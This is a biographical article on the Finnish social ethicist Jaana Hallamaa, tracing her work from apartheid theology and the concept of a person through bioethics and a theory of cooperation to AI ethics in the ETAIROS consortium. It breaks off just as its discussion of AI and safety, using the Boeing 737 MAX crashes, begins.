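# Jaana Hallamaa, Finnish social ethicist and writer on AI ethics

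## Education, professorship and work in bioethics, 1980s to 2010

Jaana Hallamaa (born in Helsinki in 1958) is a Finnish social ethicist who became professor of social ethics at the University of Helsinki's Faculty of Theology in 2002. She first worked on the concept of a person, then on bioethics and a theory of cooperation, which she published as a book in 2017. Since about 2020 she has worked on the ethics of artificial intelligence. She trained as a theologian, but her method comes from analytic philosophy, which examines concepts and arguments in detail. For more than twenty years she sat on public bodies that advise Finnish ministries and professions on ethical questions.

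Social ethics studies the moral questions that arise from institutions, policies and living together, such as how a country should share out scarce medical treatment. It is distinct from the ethics of individual conduct, which covers questions like whether a doctor may lie to a patient. Applied ethics uses moral philosophy to address practical problems in a particular field, such as medicine or technology, and bioethics is the applied ethics of medicine and the life sciences.

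A chair in this subject fits in a theology faculty because Protestant theology has long studied the moral order of state, economy and family. At Helsinki, ethics is part of systematic theology, the branch that examines the content and coherence of religious doctrine. The university's page for the subject lists three study tracks: conceptual ethics, the history of social ethics, and bioethics. Staff research ranges from medieval ideas of property to the regulation of gambling.

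### Studies and the South African research

Hallamaa described her student years in an essay for Roinila's *Miten meistä tuli filosofian tohtoreita* (2010), a collection of 89 accounts of how scholars came to write doctorates in philosophy, broadly understood. She enrolled in autumn 1977 and began with physics, chemistry and theology, but soon dropped the sciences. The theology degree then included a logic course, whose teacher, Heikki Kirjavainen, persuaded her that conceptual thinking is necessary but demanding, and perhaps therefore rare. From autumn 1979 she let her theology classmates move ahead while she concentrated on theoretical philosophy, which in Finland covers logic, the theory of knowledge and related fields.

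Hallamaa never took a degree in philosophy. She wrote that no question in the theory of knowledge excited her enough to become a way of life, but that conceptual analysis stayed with her as a difficult and unmatched approach to almost anything. She specialised in ethics, although philosophy of religion would have been the sensible choice for a theologian with that background.

The topic of Hallamaa's master's thesis grew out of the Finnish Lutheran church's dispute over the ordination of women. She noticed how arbitrarily people on all sides could cite the Bible and Christian tradition to support what they already believed. She wanted to know how such justifications work, and whether they can be used to defend anything, even something that looks plainly wrong. Apartheid was the hardest case available. Racial segregation was still the law in South Africa, and the Nederduitse Gereformeerde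 Kerk, a Reformed church that admitted only white members, defended it on theological grounds.

Her master's thesis and her licentiate thesis (the licentiate is a Finnish research degree between the master's and the doctorate) both dealt with that church's theological anthropology, its doctrine of what a human being is. The doctrine was an apt choice, since a church that preaches one gospel to all but closes its membership to most has to base the exclusion on its account of human beings. For this research, Hallamaa had to build contacts in South Africa, find and obtain sources, and learn Afrikaans. The Women of Learning profile *Jaana Hallamaa*, on the University of Helsinki's site, gives her underlying question as how the gospel of freedom turns into an instrument of oppression. Hallamaa explained there that she wanted "to understand the oppressor and the oppressor's point of view", and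 to see how people make religion into an ideology that serves political and economic interests.

Hallamaa came to ethics in an unusual way, by asking how moral reasoning that was sincerely held and took the form of an argument from shared principles could turn out so badly. She was still engaged with the subject in 2010, when she was an examiner or opponent for Lennart Henriksson's dissertation at Lund on the conflict between the same church and the World Alliance of Reformed Churches.

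Hallamaa took her master's degree in 1984. Her *Curriculum Vitae* (2016) gives 1999 as the year of her licentiate, five years after her doctorate. This is almost certainly a misprint, because by her own account she was already studying for the licentiate examinations during a year in Cologne in 1988–1989.

### The concept of a person

Simo Knuuttila, who had become professor of theological ethics and philosophy of religion while Hallamaa was writing her master's thesis, was building a school of research on ancient and medieval thought. He first proposed that she write her doctorate on the moral philosophy of Thomas Aquinas. Hallamaa spent a winter in his reading circle, working through Aristotle's *Prior Analytics* in Greek. She was also learning modern theories by writing a book on moral justification with Taina Kuovi (now Holopainen) under Knuuttila's guidance. She doubted that she would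 suit a research group under a strong leader, and turned to contemporary ethics. Knuuttila suggested the concept of a person as her topic.

In ordinary speech a person is a human being, but philosophers have used the word in a more specific sense. Ilkka Niiniluoto, whose logic lectures Hallamaa had attended, sketched its history in his opening remarks to Kotkavirta and Niemi's *Persoona* (2004). The Latin *persona* first meant an actor's mask. Early in the sixth century, Boethius defined a person as an individual substance that has reason. In 1689, John Locke defined a person as a thinking, intelligent being that can consider itself the same thinking being at different times and places. Kant added the moral demand that we always treat a human being as an end and never merely as a means. Persons in this sense are responsible for their actions and have a worth that others must respect.

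Problems arise when the two roles do not coincide, as with an embryo, a newborn or a patient in an irreversible coma, none of which can act responsibly. Niiniluoto's example was abortion, where the parties disagree about when a foetus or child becomes a person. Several English-language philosophers proposed criteria to settle such cases. Michael Tooley argued in 1972 that an organism has a serious right to life only if it has the concept of itself as a continuing subject of experiences and believes that it is such a subject. Peter Singer reserved the term "person" for rational and self-conscious beings. John Harris defined persons as beings capable of valuing their own lives.

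By criteria like these, a newborn baby is not yet a person, while some adult animals may well be. Supporters accept this for the sake of consistency, arguing that if species alone decided who is a person, we would be favouring our own kind merely because it is ours. Opponents think this result refutes the criteria. Some hold that being human is enough to be a person. Others object to deciding personhood by a test, since parents do not test an infant for self-awareness before deciding whether to treat it as someone.

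*The Prisms of Moral Personhood* (Hallamaa 1994) approaches the concept through moral theories and covers only contemporary Anglo-American ethics. Under a theory that bases morality on agreement, persons must be able to make and keep agreements, whereas under one that counts pleasure and suffering, they need only be able to feel. Two philosophers who disagree about whether a foetus is a person may therefore agree on every fact about it but differ over what morality is for. If so, no list of criteria will end the dispute, because the choice of criteria depends on the theory.

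Hallamaa defended her dissertation on 8 October 1994. Her opponent, the examiner who questions the candidate in public, was the British philosopher Brenda Almond of the University of Hull. Almond reviewed the book two years later in the Finnish theological journal *Teologinen Aikakauskirja* (Almond 1996, *Kirja-arvostelu*). The question of who belongs among moral agents came up again in connection with Hallamaa's later work. In *Yhdessä toimimisen etiikka ja oikeudenmukaisuus* (2018), the philosopher Matti Häyry discussed her 2017 book, asked whom the book's "we" includes, and referred readers to the dissertation.

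### The professorship and the bioethics projects

In 1995 Hallamaa became a docent, a title that Finnish universities give to scholars they consider qualified to teach and supervise independently. She then held temporary posts for seven years. According to her CV, she was associate professor of social ethics from September 1995 to July 1998, apart from a month in a research post, then professor of theological ethics and philosophy of religion for five months, assistant professor in the same subject from 1999 to 2001, and acting professor of social ethics for a year. She was appointed to the permanent chair on 1 August 2002. She headed the Department of Systematic Theology from the start of 2004 to the end of 2009, and spent the following academic year as a visiting fellow at Clare Hall, Cambridge.

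She won the University of Helsinki's teaching award, the Eino Kaila Award, in 1997 and shared a textbook prize with four co-authors in 2001. Some of her textbooks are for upper secondary school courses in ethics and philosophy. She was a founding member of the university's Teachers' Academy in 2013 and became a Knight, First Class, of the Order of the White Rose of Finland in 2015.

From 1997 to 1999 Hallamaa also led a project outside bioethics, on European social ethics and theological traditions, funded by SITRA, the Finnish innovation fund. According to the *Curriculum Vitae* (2018) of Päivänsalo, a research assistant on the project, it produced a book on the theology of money and the churches of Europe. The project arose from a worry about the welfare state. Finland had just joined the European Union, and Hallamaa wanted to know how a society based on a sense of responsibility for others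 had become possible, and whether it could last in a market-driven world.

Three projects belong to bioethics proper:

| Project | Years | Hallamaa's part | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept of genetic risk | 1995–1998 | Member of the group | Academy of Finland |
| Decisions in health care practices | 2003–2006 | With Ullamaija Seppälä, the principal investigator | University of Helsinki |
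| Towards a sustainable stem cell culture | 2005–2008 | Joint leader with Raimo Lahti | Academy of Finland |

The first took up an everyday medical concept that is hard to define. A genetic test can often tell a healthy person only that a disease is more likely than average, and it is not obvious whether that makes someone a patient, or what relatives with the same genes have a right to know. The stem cell project had the more practical aim, stated in its full title, of creating the "ethical, cultural and religious prerequisites" for a stable research environment. The old question about persons arose again here, because researchers obtain embryonic stem cells by taking apart an embryo a few days old. Anyone who grants that embryo the standing of a person has reason to object, however useful the cells may be. A country that wants such research to continue needs rules that people who disagree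 about the embryo can still accept, and working out those rules is a matter for social ethics more than for a scientist's conscience.

Much of Hallamaa's influence in the field came through her students. She was the main supervisor of eleven dissertations completed between 2005 and 2015, several of which examine a single practice. Janne Nikkinen (2007) compared how Oregon, New Zealand and Finland ration public health care. Heli Pruuki (2007) studied Finnish foetal screening under the title question "Who is the patient?". Karoliina Nikula (2015) studied the use of cochlear implants, devices that stimulate the hearing nerve directly, in children born deaf. Mari Stenlund (2014) asked what freedom of belief means for a person with psychosis. Ville Päivänsalo's study of John Rawls's theory of justice (2005) won a prize from the Finnish Academy of Science and Letters.

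Unlike the other ten, Topi Heikkerö's *Ethics in a Technological World* (2009) was about technology in general and covered three approaches to it. Hallamaa was supervising work on the ethics of technology about a decade before she turned to AI herself.

### Research ethics, the press and ETENE

Hallamaa joined the national advisory committee on research ethics, under the Ministry of Education, in 1998 and was its vice chair from 2001 to 2007. The committee draws up guidelines on good scientific practice and gives opinions in disputes over misconduct. From 2006 to 2008 she also sat on the Council for Mass Media, through which Finnish publishers and journalists regulate themselves. Anyone may complain to the council about a breach of good journalistic practice, and it can reprimand a newspaper or broadcaster but cannot fine one.

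She served longest on ETENE, Finland's national advisory board on social welfare and health care ethics. Virtanen (2018), in *Moniäänisyyden ja tahdikkuuden välissä*, describes it as a public expert body dating from 1998 and based on a government decree. It first covered only health care. Legislators added social care around 2009 because many of the ethical questions in the two sectors are alike, according to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Ethics advisory to encompass social and health sectors in unison*.

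Hallamaa was a deputy member from 2003, vice chair from 2006 to 2010 and chair from 2014 to 2022. Her CV gives the dates of her chairmanship as 2014–2018 because she wrote it during the first of her two terms. The government appointed her to the second term on 27 September 2018 (Sosiaali- ja terveysministeriö, *Valtakunnallinen sosiaali- ja terveysalan eettinen neuvottelukunta*, 2018).

Under the decree, ETENE discusses matters of principle, issues statements and recommendations, helps draft laws, spreads information, follows new technology in the sector from an ethical point of view, and considers the rights and position of patients and clients. It has a chair, a vice chair and up to eighteen other members. The members must include people able to speak for service users, service providers, the professions, law and research, and at least four members of parliament must sit on the board. A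 philosopher in the chair therefore has to work with physicians, patients and politicians who do not share a moral theory. *Socially enacted ethics* (Virtanen, 2023) treats the board's ethics as something members carry out in their dealings with one another, through the board's own norms and values.

Hallamaa looked back on the board's work in a February 2023 interview, published as Ikonen's *ETENE katsoo asiakas- ja potilasturvallisuutta eettiseltä kannalta* (2023). She traced such bodies to demands in the United States and Europe that patients decide about their own care and that hierarchical organisations change. During her first term as chair, the board worked mainly on a reform of health and social services that then collapsed. In her second, it turned to the environment and the well-being of the planet, until Covid-19 came to dominate public debate and left the work unfinished. She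 did not seem to mind, saying the board's work ought to be unfinished because the world is never complete.

On patient safety, Hallamaa told Ikonen that care can fail people even when nobody has broken a law, so compliance is a poor measure of safety. She also warned against relying on expertise, because the most experienced professionals make mistakes in the most obvious things when a firm routine lets their minds wander. She wanted people in all safety-critical work to stay slightly uncomfortable so that they keep asking whether something might be wrong. She was also concerned about frail people who lacked the skills or devices to use the digital services that spread during the pandemic, and she called for the same rules across the whole country.

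Kati Myllymäki, a physician who had served on the board under Hallamaa, took over as chair on 1 December 2022. The same decision, Sosiaali- ja terveysministeriö's *Valtakunnallinen sosiaali- ja terveysalan eettinen neuvottelukunta* (2022), named Janne Nikkinen as the new vice chair. Hallamaa had supervised his dissertation on rationing fifteen years earlier.

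## A theory of acting together, 2011 to 2018

Hallamaa's work in bioethics had dealt with one disputed practice at a time. Around 2011, after her year in Cambridge, she turned to the more general question of what people do, and what they owe one another, when they act together. In her 2016 CV, she called this "a deeper-reaching project" on theories of action as elements of social ethics. She was then writing a book with the working title *Multilateral Reciprocity*. She named the Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela among its sources and described his work as "profound but not particularly easy-to-grasp".

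### Tuomela and the Helsinki seminar

Tuomela studied collective intentionality, the power of minds to be jointly directed at a goal, a belief or a value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) gives a simple example of why this is hard to explain. Two people may each intend to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow, and each may know the other's plan, without intending to go together. A shared intention requires something more, but there is no mind besides theirs to hold it.

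One of Tuomela's tools for this problem is the we-attitude. A person has a we-attitude when she holds an attitude, such as an intention to clean up a park, believes the other members of her group hold it too, and believes that they all believe this of one another. She may hold it partly because the others do.

Tuomela distinguished three ways of acting together, and Hallamaa gave them plainer names, according to *Yhteisöllisyyden rajat yhteistoiminnan ja ihmisen perushyvien näkökulmasta* (Kalliokoski 2020), a dissertation she supervised. People queuing for a festival form a crowd, because each wants to get in and queuing happens to suit them all. Students who prepare for an exam together form a group, because each has a private goal but relies on the others to do their share. The members of a community act for the group's own goals and rules, and need no reason beyond these being the group's.

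The theory describes how people cooperate but leaves open whether they should. The whites-only church that Hallamaa had studied as a student could well have been a community in this sense. To turn the theory into an ethics, she had to add an account of how cooperating agents ought to treat one another.

Hallamaa developed much of the theory through her teaching. In 2012–2013 she led a master's seminar on power and influence, whose ten students also played a game she had invented about power relations in Kannelmäki, a Helsinki suburb. Several of them cited her unpublished manuscript in the book that came out of the seminar, Kalliokoski and Väisänen's *Valta ja vaikuttaminen* (2014). In her own chapter, Hallamaa asked whether the theory had made her a better supervisor. She suspected it had helped little or not at all, though she had learned from it how hard supervision is to control.

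### The argument of the 2017 book

Gaudeamus published Hallamaa's *Yhdessä toimimisen etiikka* (The Ethics of Acting Together) in 2017. In *Yhdessä toimimisen etiikka -teos haastaa tarkastelemaan myös nykyisiä kuntoutuskäytäntöjä*, Pikkarainen (2020) warned readers who work in rehabilitation that the opening pages of definitions might overwhelm them, but recommended the book for its account of how professionals and clients act together. The middle chapters draw on Tuomela for joint action, Russell Hardin for trust and Peter Morriss for power, but the argument that joins them is Hallamaa's own. Häyry set out this argument as a chain of steps, and Hallamaa seems to have accepted the main points of his version.

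The chain begins with three dimensions of agency. Intentionality means we set goals and pursue them. Rationality means we understand how causes lead to effects. Ability means we can, to a varying degree, reach the goals we set. Katariina Väisänen, one of the seminar students, illustrated all three with the example of cooking dinner. The cook has to intend to make a meal, know that the ingredients need heat, and have skills that a toddler does not yet have. The goal need not be selfish. A cook who would be content with sandwiches may make a hot meal to feed other people.

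Agents need their agency to get anything else they want, so a rational agent's most basic goal is to preserve it. Häyry calls this self-preservation in a conceptual sense, because if we are first of all agents, we stop existing when we lose our agency. But nobody can preserve their agency alone. We depend on others for much of what we pursue, and we achieve more by working together, so agency requires cooperation.

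Cooperation requires trust. Hardin held that I trust you in some matter when I expect your interests to lead you to do what I hope for. In one of his examples, from *The Brothers Karamazov*, an officer lends his regiment's money to a merchant between audits. The merchant returns it each time with a commission, until one day he denies ever having received any money. Another of the seminar students observed that trust of this kind can serve evil as well as good. Hallamaa asks for more than aligned interests. She holds that we have to make ourselves trustworthy, practise trusting others, and learn to rely on their trust in us.

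The greatest threat to trust is power. One political remedy would be to watch those who hold power and limit what they may do. In *Vakuuttava teoria toimijuuden vaalimisen etiikasta*, an admiring review that preceded his longer article, Häyry (2018) noticed that Hallamaa says little about this remedy. She instead requires people with power to adopt the moral point of view, which means treating the agency and goals of others as ends in themselves and never merely as means to their own goals. She supports this requirement by appealing to the golden rule and to Kant.

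Hallamaa follows Morriss in taking power to be an ability to bring things about, which people other than ministers and managers also have. She divides it into two kinds. An agent has sanction power if she can use promises and threats to get someone to do what he would otherwise not want to do, against his resistance or his own interests. Resource power is the ability to make circumstances more favourable for one's own action or that of others. Someone who uses it on another person's behalf adds to that person's means of reaching a goal that both regard as good. A supervisor uses sanction power when she reminds a student that his grant will run out, and resource power when she teaches him a research method.

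By this definition, everyone has power, since everyone can help or withhold help. Häyry points out that even the recipient of a gift has some power over the giver through his response.

The chain ends with the ideal of multilateral reciprocity. Unlike in ordinary reciprocity, the person I help need not help me back, as long as we can trust that help circulates and that everyone who can help does. A parent already lives by something like this when she gives her children what she will never get back, having received as much from her own parents.

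### Compulsory treatment and three kinds of society

In 2018 Hallamaa applied the theory to the welfare state. The government was trying to push through its reform of health and social services, and she argued in an article on the welfare society that new structures would not be enough. With the population ageing and services run by experts reaching their limits, she wrote, both officials and citizens would have to act differently. She described three ideals of a good society, each with its own typical way of going wrong, and acknowledged that they simplified reality.

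Compulsory treatment illustrates the differences. Finnish authorities can order a violent offender with a psychiatric diagnosis into treatment for as long as they consider the offender a danger to others. People sometimes call for similar powers over those with severe addictions, including pregnant women who use drugs or alcohol.

Such demands belong to the protective society, which prevents harm, chiefly by prohibiting things. Whoever imposes a restriction claims to know what is good for the other person. Most drivers agree that they should wear seat belts, but when a person disagrees with a restriction, protection becomes control. Hallamaa argues that control is self-defeating in treatment, which fails if the patient does not allow it and usually needs his active effort as well. People make an effort for what they themselves see as good, and compelling them means dismissing their view as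 mistaken.

The argument is stronger against coercion meant to cure than against coercion meant to protect others, because a state may detain a violent man without expecting to heal him. People also defend coercing the pregnant woman for the child's sake. Hallamaa discusses such appeals to third parties but does not think they answer the complaint about control.

A caring society would offer the same woman tax-funded services and benefits, which she could normally refuse. The danger is that care turns into guardianship. To get help that should strengthen her, she must first prove to an official how badly off she is. Hallamaa calls this a service paradox, since a person has to make herself helpless to be helped. The official starts to suspect her of exploiting the system, while she suspects that every offer hides a new restriction. Hallamaa thinks the parable of the Good Samaritan may have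 encouraged this way of seeing people in need. The man by the roadside is unconscious, and we never learn who he was or what he had planned.

The third ideal is a society that works with its citizens as peers. It would start from the woman's own goals and give her a say in how to reach them. People differ greatly in what they can do, but they are equals in that they all have goals and look for ways to reach them. Hallamaa compares the protective society to a father, the caring one to a mother, and the society of peers to siblings, who quarrel over every division of treats and chores but expect one another to take part. Disagreement is therefore normal, and citizens settle it through politics and negotiation. Citizens still need prohibitions and services, because both secure the conditions in which people can act.

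This ideal can turn into abandonment. The authorities withdraw some services in the name of responsibility, move the rest online, and leave the woman to find out which form to fill in. Sometimes they invite her to participate, but experts sure of their own knowledge give her something harmless to do and treat her views as expressions of feeling.

Hallamaa thought that Western ethics had equipped people well for the first two tasks, with theories of duty for protection and utilitarianism for care. It had given less thought to the third, perhaps because the belief that people are equals is historically recent. It is also impossible to know beforehand where cooperation between peers will lead. She concluded that such a society was only beginning, and that the main task was to stop treating people as instruments, which no collection of good practices could achieve.

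It remains unclear what officials should do when negotiation fails and the patient's settled wish is to go on drinking. According to Pikkarainen, the book requires that even a restriction be a gift to the person it restricts. Treatment against a firm refusal would seldom meet that condition.

### Häyry's examination

Häyry presented his examination of the theory at a seminar in Hallamaa's honour in June 2018, and some of her replies are recorded only in his footnotes. He placed the theory on a map of six approaches to justice: libertarianism, socialism, utilitarianism, communitarianism, the ethics of capabilities and the ethics of recognition. He found it closest to the capabilities approach of the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who holds that politics should secure ten basic capabilities for everyone, including health, practical reason and ties with other people. If our most basic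 goal is to preserve our agency, Nussbaum's list seems a fair inventory of what we need.

Hallamaa arrived at the similarities with Nussbaum independently. Häyry found only one indirect reference to Nussbaum in the book, in a note on resource power. Nussbaum started from development work in poor countries and from Aristotle and John Rawls, while Hallamaa started from the theory of action and the golden rule. When Häyry suggested that Hallamaa's position excluded three or four of the other approaches, she replied that she aimed to include as much as possible.

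Häyry's most searching question concerns motive. An egoist can grant that she needs other people and still put herself first, cooperating only as long as it benefits her. A utilitarian can promote other people's good without adopting their goals. Häyry finds that Hallamaa's appeals to Jesus and Kant do not answer the egoist or the utilitarian. Religious texts show how widely people have held the golden rule but do not settle how to apply it, and Kant's theory rests on foundations too different from Hallamaa's. Tuomela explains how people come to share goals but does not show that they ought to.

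As a repair, Häyry suggests that once we see that we all belong to one network of agents, there are no "others" whose goals we would have to adopt against our will. He admits that at this level a good story counts for more than a proof. An egoist has little reason to be persuaded, since she can accept that the network exists and go on using it. Häyry reports no reply from Hallamaa on this point, and the step from prudence to morality remains the weakest part of the argument.

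Late in the book, Hallamaa takes up the idea of recognition from Charles Taylor and Axel Honneth and writes with sympathy about marginalised groups that struggle to make themselves visible. She then argues that recognising someone as a member of a group is not enough, and that we must recognise them as a person with a worth of their own. Häyry thinks these two ideas compete. If group membership defines who someone is, the humanity they share with everyone cannot define them too. Hallamaa wants the warmth of community, and she condemns nationalism and xenophobia outright. One could reply that groups shape people without defining them, but claims based on identity would then lose much of their force. Häyry remarks that identity politics ends up fairly tame in Hallamaa's book.

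Hallamaa's three dimensions fit a healthy adult, but a newborn baby has no plans and little grasp of causes, and some people with profound intellectual disabilities never acquire these abilities. When Häyry asked her about these groups and about animals, she answered that all of them belong to the "we", animals "in a slightly different way".

Häyry suggests counting as an agent anyone who gives or receives gifts in the network of human relations, which would include the baby. But this gives the word "agent" a second, much wider meaning. The argument began with agents who understand that they must protect their agency, and a newborn does not understand this.

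The wider meaning of reciprocity also covers dogs and other animals, which give and receive in much the same sense as babies do. Hallamaa nevertheless excludes animals from multilateral reciprocity in the book, on the ground that reciprocity requires the parties to be peers in fundamentally the same position, though a baby and its parents are hardly peers in that sense either. She had met this dilemma in her dissertation on the concept of a person. When Häyry raised it at the seminar, she said that she had to limit the scope of the book somehow. This did not satisfy him, because without a further reason the exclusion looks like discrimination by species. He ended his article by hoping that she would still find time to answer.

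## The move to AI through ETAIROS, 2019 to 2021

Hallamaa next considered whether machines could count as agents. She began writing about them as part of ETAIROS, a Finnish research consortium whose name is short for "Ethical AI for the Governance of the Society". She and her colleagues first asked whether an AI system can bear moral responsibility, and then what makes such a system safe.

### The consortium and Hallamaa's part in it

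The Strategic Research Council, a body at the Academy of Finland that funds long-term research on societal problems, chose ETAIROS for funding in June 2019. According to the council's *SRC decided on the projects to be funded in 2019* (2019), it divided about 51 million euros among twelve consortia in four programmes. ETAIROS belonged to the programme on the changing role of public authority. In its *second call stage*, the council had told applicants that the government wanted all the programmes to strengthen the ethical dimension of research.

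Tampere University led the consortium, which also included the universities of Helsinki, Jyväskylä and Turku and the technical research centre VTT. The project ran from 1 June 2019 to 31 August 2025, according to VTT's *Ethical AI for the Governance of the Society*, and its first phase ended in August 2022. For the second phase, Research.fi's *Ethical AI for the Governance of the Society (ETAIROS)* lists grants of 962,980 euros to VTT, 489,382 to Tampere, 330,008 to Helsinki, 205,458 to Jyväskylä and 140,406 to Turku. Helsinki's share was about 16 per cent of the total of some 2.1 million euros. Jyrki Nummenmaa, a computer scientist, held Tampere's grant.

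Hallamaa managed the Helsinki share. The University of Helsinki lists her as project manager of a Strategic Research Council project from September 2022 to August 2025, the dates of the second phase. She also managed a project that began in August 2019, with Taina Kalliokoski and Raine Haikarainen as principal investigators.

The consortium wanted to find ways to steer the development and use of AI, to learn what helps or hinders its ethical use in particular settings, and to produce tested methods for designing and governing it. A status report by ETAIROS (2019) listed settings including traffic, national defence, health and social services, and home care for old people. One group of researchers would ask how a system that constantly learns from live data on people's behaviour could be ethical. The report also noted that many studies had sketched guidelines for ethical AI but only a few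 had looked at how anyone applied them, a gap Hallamaa would return to.

The Helsinki theologians worked under grant 327352 in the first phase. The consortium's many disciplines included moral philosophy and safety science, and the theologians' publications draw on both.

### The collaborators

Kalliokoski was a postdoctoral researcher who had applied Hallamaa's concepts in her dissertation on communality. Haikarainen, an independent researcher at the university, was writing a book on how thinking about safety had developed in aviation. He brought knowledge of a field where people had spent decades working out how to trust automatic systems with lives.

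Jaana Leikas managed VTT's share of ETAIROS. She and six colleagues had already written a report for the Prime Minister's Office, *Artificial intelligence in authority use* (Koivisto, Leikas and colleagues, 2019), on whether public authorities' use of AI was ethically and socially acceptable. Later, in *Governing Ethical AI Transformation*, Leikas, Johri and colleagues (2022) studied the ethics board of AuroraAI, a state programme meant to ease citizens' dealings with the authorities.

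In about 2021, Hallamaa, Leikas and four others wrote an ETAIROS policy brief, *Suomeen tarvitaan koordinoitu, vastuullisuutta korostava tekoälypolitiikka* (Finland needs a coordinated AI policy that stresses responsibility). The researchers had interviewed decision-makers in the public and private sectors. They found that excessive caution, lack of skill and uncertainty about how to use AI responsibly were slowing its adoption. Finland was putting about 215 million euros into AI development, while France planned to invest 1.5 billion by 2022.

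The six proposed a national advisory board to draw up a responsible AI policy and follow its progress. Because the effects of technology already in use are hard to undo, they wanted developers and officials to assess a system's effects before anyone used it, and to check afterwards whether it had brought the expected benefits. They also thought laws should regulate what AI does to people and society rather than one technology after another.

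Much of the brief's case rests on competitiveness, on the grounds that a small country cannot outspend France but can stand out by being responsible. This may have been the right argument for ministers, but it supports ethics only as long as responsible AI sells. In their own 2020 paper, Hallamaa and Kalliokoski had warned that economic expectations could hide AI's effects on human agency.

### Researchers' duties and the FCAI board

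Hallamaa also sat on the Ethics Advisory Board of the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), a research centre that the Academy of Finland supports. In September 2020 she and another member, the sociologist Karoliina Snell, wrote *Ethics in AI research* for FCAI, a short essay on why published principles were having so little effect. They argued that anyone can endorse fairness or human-centred design in general terms, but that such terms leave it unclear what a researcher should do. They therefore listed researchers' responsibilities according to whom they are owed.

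Researchers owe society useful results, since society pays for much of their work. But public goals conflict, and efficiency may be hard to combine with privacy or equal access. Politicians also like findings that suit their plans, and some researchers are willing to supply them. Hallamaa and Snell thought science serves society best by being critical, even when governments, companies or the public don't welcome its results.

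Researchers' duty to the people they study began in medicine, where abuses, above all in Nazi Germany, led to codes that protect research subjects. AI researchers seldom put anyone at physical risk. They work with registers and other data, and the people described there may not know that the data was collected or what it contains. This distance makes it easy for researchers to overlook what matters to those people. Finnish practice did not correct this, because register-based studies did not go through ethical review in advance, and AI research on traffic or the environment faced looser rules than medical research.

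To the scientific community, researchers owe honesty and care. One dishonest researcher casts doubt on the work of the others as well.

The list is more practical than a set of principles, because each duty is owed to someone who can complain. It works less well for harms that appear only when somebody else applies the research. Hallamaa and Snell saw this problem, and asked how far researchers must foresee later uses of their work and where research ends and application begins. They suggested that projects might need a social impact assessment, but did not say who should carry it out.

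The advisory board could not do so. It did not formally approve research plans, but advised projects that asked for help. FCAI describes the aim as strengthening "the sensitivity of their antennae in ethics". Some board members, including Leikas, developed an Ethics Exercise Tool, a set of questions for research teams to discuss before, during and after a project. The tool is voluntary, so teams can ignore it. Leikas and Floréen explain that a team using it considers what its work might lead to, what assumptions the work rests on, whom to invite into the discussion, and how to change course in response. They hold that nobody can outsource ethical reflection, because the answers depend on the context.

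### Can a machine be a moral agent?

In a 2020 conference paper, Hallamaa and Kalliokoski directly addressed how AI systems challenge the conditions of moral agency. They began with the three dimensions of agency from the 2017 book and asked what else a moral agent needs. To answer this, they turned to Thomas Aquinas, on whom Knuuttila had once wanted Hallamaa to write her doctorate. Aquinas's first rule for action is that we must do and pursue good and avoid evil. To follow it, an agent has to tell good from bad and commit itself to the good. Since deeds are good or bad largely because of their effects on others, the agent must also be able to look beyond its own interests, as a member of a community whose members praise and blame one another.

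Hallamaa and Kalliokoski denied that AI systems meet these conditions. They relied on a 2019 argument by the philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, which uses Alfred Mele's theory of autonomy. On this view, a person's responsibility for an act depends partly on how they acquired the values behind it. People acquire their values over a lived history, whereas an AI system's preferences are engineered into it, which would count as manipulation if done to a human being. The system can behave as if it pursued goals, but the goals are not authentically its own. Hakli and Mäkelä concluded that no future technology could change this. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski agreed, provided that the argument was sound.

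The argument is open to doubt, because children do not choose their first values either. One can reply that a child grows up to examine and revise what her parents taught her. But then what matters is the ability to revise, and it is less obvious that no machine could ever have it. The appeal to history also has the awkward consequence that if a laboratory could assemble an adult who thought and felt exactly as we do, she would not be responsible for anything she did on her first day, however carefully she had considered it. Learning systems raise another difficulty, since their developers often cannot predict which preferences training will produce. This weakens the link between the machine's goals and its designers' intentions, though it does not show that the goals are the machine's own.

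Hallamaa and Kalliokoski illustrated their view with software that assigns doctor's appointments. Its designers can make the queue fairer by adding rules that account for urgency, age or signs of vulnerability. The program runs these rules like any other code. A patient who has waited unjustly long would rightly blame the designers. The example is convincing but easy, because few people would be tempted to blame a booking system.

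Hallamaa and Kalliokoski also concluded that working with an AI system is not fully joint action, because the system cannot be responsible and so cannot share responsibility for the outcome. They used a definition from the philosophy of social action, by which two or more individuals act jointly if each intentionally does something in the true belief that by doing so they will reach an end that each of them has. On this account, everyone who takes part is responsible for the outcome, both individually and together with the others. They were replying to the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who had held that groups made up of human beings and artefacts can act.

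The argument has a gap, because the definition includes intentions, beliefs and shared ends but not responsibility. Two four-year-olds can build a sandcastle together without being morally responsible for much. One could therefore accept that machines are never to blame and still think that some might be partners in a limited sense. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski wrote in the same paper that human agency comes in degrees and begins when a baby notices that crying brings someone to the cot, but they did not extend the idea of degrees to machines.

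Their practical worry was that people would lose sight of who is responsible. When a complex system causes harm, it can be impossible to trace the harm to a particular person, a problem philosophers call a responsibility gap. Blaming the machine would only appear to close the gap. They wanted to reconsider the limits of human responsibility instead.

The rest of the paper turns to how AI affects human agents. AI changes what people think they can do. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski saw no foreseeable limit to what machines would do better than people, and feared that humans, who fall ill, grow old and make mistakes, would come to look like an unnecessary cost. AI also influences which goals people set. Dating and shopping services rank the options before users see them, and users who do not know how the ranking works may spend time and money on something they were unlikely to get. Finally, people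 need reliable information to choose sensible means to their goals, but the algorithms that select their news can spread falsehoods.

The evidence for these effects was uneven. Psychologists had found that people feel less in charge of their actions when a computer assists them, and that they show different personality traits when talking to an AI than when talking to a person. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski inferred that such cooperation may weaken the sense of moral responsibility. That is plausible, but people who feel less in control during a task do not necessarily care less about its consequences. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski also say little about people whom the same technology makes more capable, such as those who can now read a language they never learned.

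### The Boeing 737 MAX and the safety of whole systems

A year later the group turned from responsibility to safety. Hallamaa, Haikarainen and Kalliokoski (2021) wrote *Tekoälyteknologiat ja turvallisuus* (AI technologies and safety) for a general academic readership and took their main example from Haikarainen's field. Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in autumn 2018 and spring 2019, killing 346 people. Until then, commercial flying had seemed almost perfectly safe. In 2017 passengers made 4.1 billion journeys on the large international airlines without an accident.

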